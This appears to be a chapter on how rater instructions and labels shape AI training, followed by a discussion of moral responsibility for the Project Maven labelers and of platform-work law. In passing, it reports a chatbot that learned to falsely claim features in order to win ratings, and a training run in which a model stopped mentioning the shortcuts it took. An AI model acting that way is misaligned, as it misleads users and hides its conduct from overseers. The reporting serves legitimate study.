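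The share of items to which the two groups gave significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Chance alone could produce the figure for comments, because the test counts up to 5% of items as different even when the groups are the same. But the small average difference across all 2,000 comments was too consistent to be chance. The groups differed more on disputed items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the first group disagreed with the rest of that group, 63% got significantly different labels.

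These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary items, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. They also recruited the groups in successive batches instead of randomly assigning workers to them, though they found that differences in age and gender did not explain the result.

### Why the feature labels were harsher

Part of the gap could arise because marking three features gives a worker three chances to make a mistake. Suppose a worker wrongly marks each feature 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The worker would correctly leave all three blank on about 73% of innocent items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the answers would wrongly imply a violation on about 27%. Someone who answers a single question about the rule with the same error rate would flag only 10% of innocent items. If the mistakes tend to occur together, perhaps because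 a careless worker marks everything, the 27% falls toward 10%.

But the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The workers who judged the rule also marked features, and they marked 11 of the 12 less often than the workers who never saw the rule. If only the arithmetic mattered, both groups would have marked each feature equally often. The two causes could also work together. If knowing the rule cut the error rate for each feature from 10% to 5%, marking features would wrongly imply a violation about 14% of the time instead of 27%.

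Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether it breaks a rule. People may use a higher threshold for this decision than for a factual one because a mistaken verdict may harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the size of the gaps very well. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs, and smaller for clothes and comments, where a verdict of "violation" more directly accuses a person.

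The researchers also tested two other explanations on part of the data. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than violated it, made no significant difference. The order in which people gave their verdict and marked the features did not matter either.

### Why background context did not close the gap

The workers who saw the rule may have judged differently only because they had more context. A skirt might seem short for an office but not for a party. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues had a third group mark the same features after reading what the features would help to evaluate: whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", whether dogs would be out of place in small indoor spaces, or whether comments were "respectful".

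Even with the description, the third group's labels still differed significantly, on average, from the normative labels under all four rules. For meals and dogs, they did not differ significantly from the labels of the group that had read no description. The third group and the people judging the rule still gave significantly different labels to as many as half of the disputed items. For comments, adding the description raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to about 10%.

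Raters can know the setting, and even something about the purpose, without knowing the question their labels will answer. A client could describe the patients who use a medical chatbot, ask raters whether each answer mentions a supplement, and still get labels that poorly predict whether people would say an answer broke the rule on supplements. To get normative labels, the client has to show raters the rule and ask whether each answer breaks it. The client can do this without revealing its name or the product, which is some support for giving raters the rule and leaving out the rest.

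The experiment did not include raters who marked only features but knew that a single mark would count as a violation. If such raters gave the same labels as the people who judged the rule, a client could keep the convenient checklist and just explain to raters how it works. If they gave different labels, raters would need to decide themselves whether the rule was violated.

### What models learn from each kind of label

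Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Under all four rules, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives. The loss of accuracy was about as large as when the researchers added 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the training data.

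For forum comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved accuracy by 2.1%. The comparison is rough because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

The test favored the models trained on normative labels because it scored every model by how well it matched people's direct verdicts. That is the right test for a forum that wants to reproduce those verdicts. But there is no authoritative answer to whether a dog is too large for an apartment, and a school might have good reasons to be stricter about sugar than most people are. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the more lenient verdicts are correct. A developer who only wants to know whether the ginkgo answer states a dose needs a descriptive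 label.

The result may matter for the rubrics that experts now write for AI companies. A grader that checks an answer against ten criteria and adds up the results also splits one verdict into parts. Balagopalan and colleagues tested people, so we don't know if language models that grade answers have the same tendency. To find out, the neurologist who wrote the criteria could also give an overall verdict on each of a sample of answers, and these verdicts could be compared with the rubric's totals.

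### Personal opinions and common standards

A direct question can still be ambiguous. "Is this post hateful?" could mean "Do you find it hateful?" or "Does it meet our definition of hate speech?" Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whoever creates a dataset should choose one of these meanings and make it clear to annotators. They call guidelines that invite personal opinions "descriptive" and guidelines that impose one standard "prescriptive". (This is a different sense of "descriptive" from Balagopalan and colleagues', who would call both approaches descriptive.)

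To illustrate the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and got detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition of hate speech.

Two annotators in the first group agreed about a post 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% in the second group and 72.5% in the third. Since people often agree by chance on a yes-or-no question, Röttger and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. So detailed guidance increased agreement, but asking about "the criteria" did not do so by itself. People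 who had only a short definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were good. Whether high agreement is desirable depends on what the labels are for. A social media company that enforces one content policy needs labels that follow that policy, so disagreement means that an annotator has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. But somebody has to decide whose standard to write down, and no guidelines cover every case. Even Facebook's moderators, whose guidelines ran to 300 pages according to a 2021 leak, presumably had to use their own judgment sometimes.

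Guidelines that invite opinions are better for finding out how different people see the same post, or for predicting whether users would accept a model's decision. Disagreement may be the most useful part of such data, and a majority vote would discard it. Getting enough people is difficult, though. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected opinions from 641 annotators, but on only 15 examples. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per item and can't represent a population as a large survey can. It is also hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake.

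Raters can answer either kind of question without knowing the product, as long as they know which kind they are being asked. They also need to believe what they are told about this, which is hard if the client refuses to pay for unusual answers.

### Two standards in one reward model

Confusion about the question does more lasting damage when a developer pools raters' judgments. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the patient with tardive dyskinesia and are told only to pick the better one. Sixty judge by helpfulness and choose answer A, which recommends ginkgo. Forty judge by safety and choose answer B, which refers the patient to a doctor. Under the usual formula for reward models, the best fit scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

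The 0.41 depends on how many raters happened to read the instructions each way, so it doesn't measure the answers by either standard. It would become −0.41 if the proportions were reversed. Raters might have unanimously preferred A if they had all judged helpfulness, or B if they had all judged safety. The developer also can't distinguish this case from one in which all 100 raters used the same standard and found the answers almost equally good.

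Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It can be the standard the rater used, the rater's identity, or even the day of the week. They proved that, with enough data, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

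A Borda count ignores how much people care. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. In an invented case where 80% of students lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, including the information helps by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points below the alternative.

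Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The developer has to collect another kind of data, such as ratings of how much each answer would help, or find out what the context was.

They also used real data to test the effect of mixing standards. Anthropic had published a set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

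| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness recognized helpful answers nearly as well as the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it rated the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness almost never did this, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

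Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of plausible scores instead of one. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful gets a wide range because the comparisons conflict. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the better version of this method preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness.

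The raters in this case knew which question they were answering, but someone later combined their answers without recording the question. Telling the raters more would not have helped. An extra column in the dataset identifying the question would have let the developer train two reward models and decide openly how to balance them. The remedy with ranges is more useful when no such record could exist, for instance because raters interpreted the same instructions differently without realizing it.

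### Teaching raters how a model will interpret their choices

Every training method relies on an assumption about what a rater's choice means. Different assumptions often lead to the same conclusion when raters judge a single chatbot answer, but they can lead to different conclusions when raters judge a series of actions. Suppose one AI agent orders ginkgo for a patient without checking whether it interacts with their medication, and no harm results. Another agent checks first, and by then the pharmacy has sold out. A rater who judges results would prefer the first agent, while one who judges the quality of decisions would prefer the second. If the training method relies on the wrong assumption about how raters chose, the developer will misunderstand what they want.

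Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices fit the assumption. Participants learned that a vehicle on a grid lost one point for every move, gained one for every coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They then watched pairs of short clips of the vehicle. In one three-move clip, for example, it could collect three coins and break even, while in another it could head straight for the goal and be three points down when the clip ended. The first clip has the higher score, but the second may show better decisions. The researchers tried to get one group to choose by score and another by the quality of decisions, and compared each with a group they hadn't tried to influence.

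They first showed groups of about 40 people the relevant number next to each clip. This strongly moved people's choices in the intended direction, and the rewards that a program learned from those choices led to better driving more often. But a developer can't do this in practice, because doing so requires already knowing the reward that the program is trying to learn.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next taught people to calculate the number themselves, with examples, practice and feedback. Each group had only 10 people, but both kinds of training clearly affected their choices. Training people to judge decisions also improved the learned rewards, but training them to judge by score made the rewards worse. The researchers attributed the worse rewards to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from scores alone.

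People trained on the vehicle then judged a spaceship in a different game. Those trained to go by score still did so, but those trained to judge decisions chose no differently from untrained people. The latter group of trainees reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so the training may have tired them. They also had less room to improve, because even untrained people tended to judge the quality of decisions.

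Changing the question was the easiest approach but the least reliable. With nine people per group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly toward the score. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on choices, though the learned rewards improved with both questions. In a version of the game that involved luck, neither the decision-making question nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", had a significant effect in the intended direction. The new question pushed people significantly toward a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

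These experiments were small and used simple games, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by training raters of real AI agents. They do suggest that raters can learn a fairly technical meaning for their choices, and that developers should test a new wording before relying on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could partly check this because they had taught everyone the point values. Nobody has written down the values of real raters, so it would be hard to know whether training had helped them express a view or had replaced it.

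### Showing the consequences before asking for a judgment

Even raters who know the question may lack the facts to answer it. A rater asked which of two answers is more helpful has to predict what will happen to someone who relies on each one, and a persuasive answer can distort that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that relying on such predictions rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. They propose simulating what the user does next and how it turns out, then showing the evaluator the result before asking for feedback.

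In their main test, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products without seeing all the features. For instance, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback an evaluator gave straight after the conversation, and another on feedback the evaluator gave after learning whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. A larger language model played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice they tested, 10,000 of them for training.

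They then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. People who bought nothing scored 0, and people whose purchase didn't meet their requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
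| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either. But people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

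The experiment doesn't show that human raters would train a better chatbot if they saw the consequences, because all the training feedback came from a language model. The results from human participants make that more plausible, since people shopping with the first chatbot lowered their ratings by more than a point once they knew the outcome.

A simulated outcome gives the evaluator information that a general warning about the stakes does not. An evaluator who is warned that customers could waste their money still has to guess whether this customer did. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect, because Liang and colleagues generate it without using what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by distorting the prediction.

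The method suits questions like whether a television has a certain resolution, where a bad outcome is a sign of bad advice. It is harder to apply to medicine, because a patient might take ginkgo on a chatbot's advice and happen to improve, and a rater who saw only that outcome would reward the chatbot for luck. Showing raters a range of likely outcomes would be fairer, but the developer would need to know how likely each one was.

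### Labels that outlive their purpose

Even a developer who tells raters everything can't warn them about uses that nobody has thought of yet. Collecting labels costs much more than copying them, so people often apply existing labels to something new. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use factual labels, often ones collected for another purpose, to train systems that judge whether someone has broken a rule. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove because companies disclose so little. They did find factual labels behind such judgments in systems that check clothing on construction sites, filter toxic comments, and supervise online exams, among others.

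The same problem arises when records made for other purposes are used as labels. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, was trained on data about who had been arrested again. Arrests depend partly on where the police look and whom they suspect, not just on who committed a crime.

A training signal can also end up in the wrong place by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it also discouraged the model from writing about them. The mistake is similar to reusing a human label for another purpose, although the signal here was a training penalty.

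Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any model Google released, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

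The easiest protection for human labels is to store the exact wording of the question with the data, along with the guidelines and what raters knew about how their labels would be used. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that people who publish datasets and models disclose this information and state which uses the datasets and models suit. They also advise anyone deploying a model to judge whether rules have been broken to test it on people's direct judgments of that question, collected in the setting where the model will be used.

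The test can be small. Suppose a developer has old labels that record whether medical answers mention supplements, and wants to use them to detect harmful advice. It could take 200 of the answers and ask several clinicians whether each one is harmful. If 60 are labeled as mentioning supplements and the clinicians find 35 harmful, the developer needs to look at where the two sets of labels disagree. Lowering the total wouldn't fix the problem, because the 35 may include answers that the old labels missed. If nearly all the disagreements are borderline cases, relabeling those may be enough. If the clinicians also object to answers that never mention a supplement, the old labels don't cover some kinds of harmful advice, and the developer will have to collect new ones.

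## Are people responsible for uses of their work that they did not know about?

In October 2017 Google sent overhead surveillance images to CrowdFlower, a company whose online workers marked the objects in them. The images were for a United States military project, but nobody told the workers. Even if the project was wrong, it seems harsh to blame them for labeling the images. But many people who contribute to a harm can say they didn't know what their work was for, and that excuse is better in some cases than in others.

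The workers lacked two facts, the purpose and the client. They had instructions, and presumably understood the question on their screens.

### What the Project Maven labelers knew

Project Maven was a Pentagon initiative to develop AI to help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) pieced together the labelers' part in it from emails, leaked documents and interviews. Google was developing the software, and CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, supplied the people who taught the software to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects. The plan was to let officials select any building on a screen and see the people and vehicles linked to it.

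The best evidence of what the labelers knew is a September 2018 statement by Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, that they did not know they were working for Google or for the military. This was normal, because customers could choose whether to identify themselves and mostly didn't. Former workers on the platform described it similarly. One said workers usually learned the reason for a task, for example that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognize it, but not which company would receive the data. Another said the platform named the final client in only a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

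The Intercept did not identify any of these workers as having labeled images for Maven, so we don't know what the Maven labelers thought the images were for. They probably knew they were teaching a computer to recognize objects, but someone making maps or surveying traffic could have described the work the same way.

Google's own engineers did find out about Maven. AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* describes how one engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, and how many colleagues feared that the technology would single out targets for killing. Several employees resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the work after the first phase. Pleskow knew of no similar discontent among Figure Eight's workers. Perhaps they didn't mind, but they also had few ways to question a client's decisions, and most of them probably couldn't tell whether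 they had labeled these images.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. They call the knowledge requirement the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness center. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

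The entry distinguishes four things that John may need to be aware of before we can blame him. The table applies them to the labelers, on the assumption that Maven was wrong. (If it was justified, they don't need an excuse.)

| Awareness of | John | A Maven labeler |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The button starts a treadmill with someone on it | The boxes will train software for military drones |
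| Its moral significance | Pressing the button is wrong, or will hurt Mary | Helping is wrong, or may help to kill people |
| Its consequences | Mary may break an arm | The wrong people may die |
| The alternatives | Leaving the button alone | Doing another task instead |

The labelers probably lacked the first three. They may have known that they could do something else, but they had no particular reason to.

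Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight has to be. Some think John must have realized that Mary might break her arm, while others think he only had to realize that somebody might get hurt. On the looser view, a labeler who believed that the images would help hurt people could not use ignorance of the drones as an excuse.

It is less clear whether the labelers had control. Nobody forced them to accept the task, but they had no influence over what Google or the Air Force did with the results.

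### When ignorance is a person's own fault

John's excuse is much weaker if he threw away the manual or ignored a sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that a later action is wrong. A labeler who skipped a page explaining what the images were for would have committed one. On the usual view, John is to blame for Mary's injury only if he is to blame for not reading the sign.

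Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that this view would excuse most people who do wrong without realizing it. We can blame John for ignoring the sign only if he knew that ignoring it was wrong. If he didn't know, we have to find an earlier benighting act that explains why, and then ask the same question about that act. The chain can end only in something John did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he shouldn't. Rosen calls this an akratic act and concludes that it is "the only possible locus of original responsibility". People rarely keep themselves ignorant while believing that they shouldn't, so few of them would be to blame.

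The argument covers ignorance about morality as well as ignorance of facts. It implies that a Google executive who knew all about the drones but sincerely saw nothing wrong with them would be blameless, unless the executive had at some point knowingly refused to think about the question. Most philosophers take results like this as a sign that the argument is wrong, but they disagree about where it fails.

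William FitzPatrick argues that we can blame people for ignorance they could reasonably have avoided if it comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity, even if they don't recognize these as vices. Neil Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect people to question their views if they can see no reason to.

Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert treat moral ignorance differently from factual ignorance. They think someone who knowingly harms others may show too little concern for them, even if that person doesn't believe the harm is wrong. George Sher and Randolph Clarke would sometimes also blame people who didn't know the facts. In Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A long dispute at the school distracts her, and she forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is to blame because she could and should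 have remembered.

These philosophers would disagree sharply about the executive, but probably not about the labelers. The labelers hadn't forgotten or ignored anything; Google and Figure Eight had not given them the information. Even Sher's standard, one of the most demanding, depends on what people could have known from the evidence they had.

Suppose, though, that one labeler recognized the type of image, thought there was a one in five chance it was for a military drone program, and carried on without asking. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who aren't sure whether an action is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty isn't their fault, because people who might be about to harm others should show restraint. So the suspicious labeler has a weaker excuse than the others. Rosen would still accept the excuse unless the labeler believed they ought to stop.

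A labeler's failure to ask how the work would be used may matter less than the decision to keep working. Failing to ask is a benighting act only if it causes the ignorance, and Figure Eight kept most customers anonymous, so asking would probably have achieved nothing. If Figure Eight had answered such questions honestly, a labeler who didn't ask would have been choosing to remain ignorant.

### Many hands

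If we excuse the labelers, we still don't know who is responsible, because other people in the project have excuses too. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they were at fault and helped to cause it. In a large software project, the people whose actions led most directly to a harm often did not make the important decisions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning has made the problem worse. One group may define the task and choose the data, another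 may train the model, and another may monitor it in use. Any of them may rely on ready-made models from other companies.

When a general-purpose model does harm in a particular product, it is hard to tell whether the people who made the model failed to explain its limits or the people who used it failed to check that it was suitable. Labels raise the same difficulty, because boxes drawn around trucks in images could be used to plan roads or to guide drones. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing the source of such harms is a technical challenge that people can address, so a company can't simply say that nobody could know the source.

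Suppose the Maven software mistakes a farm vehicle for a military one, and people die in the strike that follows. The labelers didn't know about the drones. Figure Eight passed on its client's instructions, and Google's engineers didn't choose the target. The analyst trusted the software, and the commander trusted the analyst. Each of them has at least a partial excuse, and it's possible that nobody is held responsible for the deaths.

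### Individual shares

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, still holds individuals responsible for an outcome, insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. These individuals are easier to identify when the outcome is described narrowly. Nobody can say which individual caused a drone program, but it should be possible to find out who at Google decided not to tell the labelers about the military.

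Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance for people in charge. Executives can be responsible without foreseeing which subordinate would make which mistake, because some kinds of failure are common enough that any competent official should expect them. Similarly, a manager who sends military images to strangers around the world should expect some of them to object to the purpose, even without knowing which ones.

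However, Thompson accepts that an organization can do far more damage than any of its members could reasonably answer for, and that their individual shares of responsibility may not add up to the whole harm. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organization works and correct its faults, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if the same failure happens again. A labeling company could, for instance, make one person responsible for deciding what workers must learn about each project.

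### Complicity

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, holds that people can be responsible for what they participate in even if their own participation made no difference. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains that we normally assume people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Members of a group that does something terrible can often truthfully say that they neither made a difference nor had control. For example, if five people labeled each of a million images, removing one person's labels would probably have no noticeable effect on the resulting software.

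For a labeler who knew about Maven, this would rule out the common excuse that "the software would have worked without me." But the actual labelers intended only to label images, and perhaps to help a computer recognize objects, so it is hard to describe them as participants in a military project they had never heard of.

Someone who knew about the drones but only wanted the money is a harder case, because they didn't share the project's aim. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle so that people can be to blame for knowingly participating in a collective wrong.

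In Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's theory, as Reagle summarizes it in *What is complicity?*, people are not complicit if they don't know that they are contributing or don't know that the action is wrong. People who know both but contribute involuntarily are complicit but not to blame. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Reagle gives the example of an engineer who will lose her job if she refuses to help build an oppressive system. She is complicit, though the threat may reduce her blame. According to the same summary, people are also complicit if they should have known that they were contributing to a harm, which could include the labeling company even if it never asked Google about the images.

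### Collective responsibility

Holding Google, Figure Eight or the Defense Department responsible as an organization may seem simpler. Organizations can pay compensation and change their practices, which individual labelers can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a common concern that blaming a group may be unjust to members who didn't directly cause the harm. This matters less for the labelers, because they were hardly members of Google or the Defense Department and didn't even know they were working for them.

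Thompson's objection is more serious in this case. If only the organization is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. The executive who approved Google's work on Maven would then be no more to blame than the engineer who resigned in protest.

### Responsibility without fault

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) is about harm that results from many individually harmless actions. Floridi proposes holding everyone who helped to cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. They can be released from some or all of that responsibility, for example by showing that they weren't involved. The aim is to make people prevent further harm rather than to punish them.

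Two Dutch court cases suggest that responsibility may depend on how easily a person could have corrected the situation. Dutch cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. When a third cyclist joined a pair, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. On one river, at most three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

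By default, the labelers would be as responsible for Maven's harms as Google. That sounds absurd, and Floridi concedes that the system can be unfair. He thinks that in some tragic cases people are responsible for things they couldn't have prevented, but that in other cases the system is fairer if everyone knows about it in advance, as the cyclists did. The labelers didn't know they were contributing to Maven, so they couldn't have known they would share responsibility for it. They also had about as little power to stop it as the three boats had to prevent a fourth from mooring.

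Telling the labelers about Maven would have made them more like the cyclists, but only if they could easily have stopped labeling. Floridi notes that a highly successful executive can more easily challenge a boss or resign than a young employee can. A labeler who needs the platform's pay to buy food may have even less choice.

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that people who agree responsibility is distributed still have to decide how to distribute it, often without knowing what each person contributed. It may help to divide responsibility by kind. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that after an unlawful attack, a company could compensate the victims, the commander's career could suffer, and someone else could be held criminally liable. Under this approach, the labelers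 could reasonably face none of these consequences.

### What Google and Figure Eight owed

The labelers owed their client careful work, and should have given some thought to any serious suspicions they had about the images. Google owed the labelers more information than it gave them. It knew the purpose when it sent the images, and could have described the work as military surveillance without naming itself. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for something a person does that leaves that same person ignorant. Google's silence instead left the labelers ignorant, and a client that keeps workers ignorant of how their work will be used can't expect them to share responsibility for that use.

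Figure Eight dealt with both the client and the workers. The reporting doesn't establish whether it knew in October 2017 that the images were for the military. If it didn't know, it should have asked, and it could have turned down the contract if Google refused to answer. If it knew, it should have insisted on giving workers at least a general description. It could also have let all its workers opt out of military projects in advance, which would have respected some of their objections without revealing anything about a particular client.

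### Why workers might be owed the truth anyway

Telling the labelers might not have improved the labels at all. Knowing the purpose did little for accuracy in Chandler and Kapelner's cell-labeling experiment, and marking objects in overhead images is a fairly similar task. But there is an argument for disclosure that doesn't depend on accuracy:

1. Some people have serious moral objections to helping with certain uses, such as choosing targets for drones.
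2. They can refuse on those grounds only if they know about the use before they do the work.
3. Agreeing to label images isn't the same as agreeing to a use that the client knew about and left out.
4. So a client that plans such a use should tell workers before they accept the task.

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers "absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on", especially if it is morally or politically controversial. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States. We don't know where the Maven labelers lived, but some people in those countries would have had political reasons not to help the American military, while others would have been glad to. Gizmodo contrasted the labelers with Google's employees, whose revolt helped make the company back away from Pentagon work that executives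 hoped could be worth up to $346 million.

The argument still applies if the labelers were blameless. A pacifist who learns that she helped train targeting software may accept that it wasn't her fault and still be angry that nobody gave her a choice.

Ordinary employees rarely know every use of their work. A steelworker can't find out where each beam goes, and the steel company doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. This is a good reason not to require clients to disclose everything. But steelworkers usually know who employs them and roughly what the company sells, whereas the labelers didn't. Clients could have a narrower duty to disclose their main intended use and what type of client they are, when either would lead many people to refuse the work. Choosing military targets clearly qualifies, though other uses would sometimes be hard to judge.

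Uses also change after the work is done. A client that buys labels for traffic research can't disclose a military contract that it hasn't signed yet, and workers can't take back labels that have already trained a model. At most, the client can describe its present plans and promise not to use the labels for certain other purposes without asking. Those promises would have to bind anyone who later bought the data. This doesn't excuse Google, because the Maven images were for the military from the beginning.

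More worryingly, disclosure could shift blame to people who have little choice. A client could mention defense work in its terms, have workers click "accept", and later claim that the workers had agreed to it. The Venezuelan trainers in Miceli and Posada's study did something similar when they blamed workers in advance for any crash that a mislabeled police car might cause. Reviewers who give the final approval can face the same problem.

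This is a good reason to let workers decline a project without damaging their approval rating, and preferably to offer them another at the same pay, but it doesn't justify secrecy. People who take objectionable work because they need the money have at least a partial excuse, and many would still want to know what they were doing. A client worried about blaming them unfairly can state in the contract that it is responsible for how it uses the labels.

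The argument from consent is persuasive when the client already plans a controversial use, but it is much weaker for routine commercial uses, which few workers would refuse.

### What the law requires

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026) reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with 38 abstentions, and that the United States voted against. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the treaty covers online work and self-employed people, so it could apply to labelers like those at Figure Eight.

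The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) entitles platform workers to several kinds of information:

- how much they will receive and what the platform has deducted
- whether automated systems monitor or evaluate them, or make decisions about their work
- on request, a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work
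- the terms and conditions of their employment or engagement

The Convention doesn't require platforms to tell workers what their work is for or who ordered it. A country could perhaps interpret "terms and conditions" to include these facts, but governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and platforms would probably argue that clients' names and plans qualify. The right to leave a dangerous situation wouldn't help a labeler who was worried about killing other people, because the danger must be to the worker's own life or health.

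Workers have more protection when the data are about them. Governments must ensure that workers' personal data are processed for the legitimate purpose they were collected for. This would give some protection against unexpected uses to a platform worker who uploaded a photograph of their own identity card, but not to one who labeled a photograph of somebody else's truck.

The Convention was also not yet in force in 2026. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so the earliest possible date is June 2027. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

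The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, deals mainly with employment status and automated management. Its transparency rules focus on systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. A 2019 EU directive on working conditions comes closer to requiring disclosure of the client, since employers must tell temporary agency workers which company they will work for as soon as this is known. But that directive covers people in an employment relationship, and most crowd-work platforms classify their workers as independent contractors.

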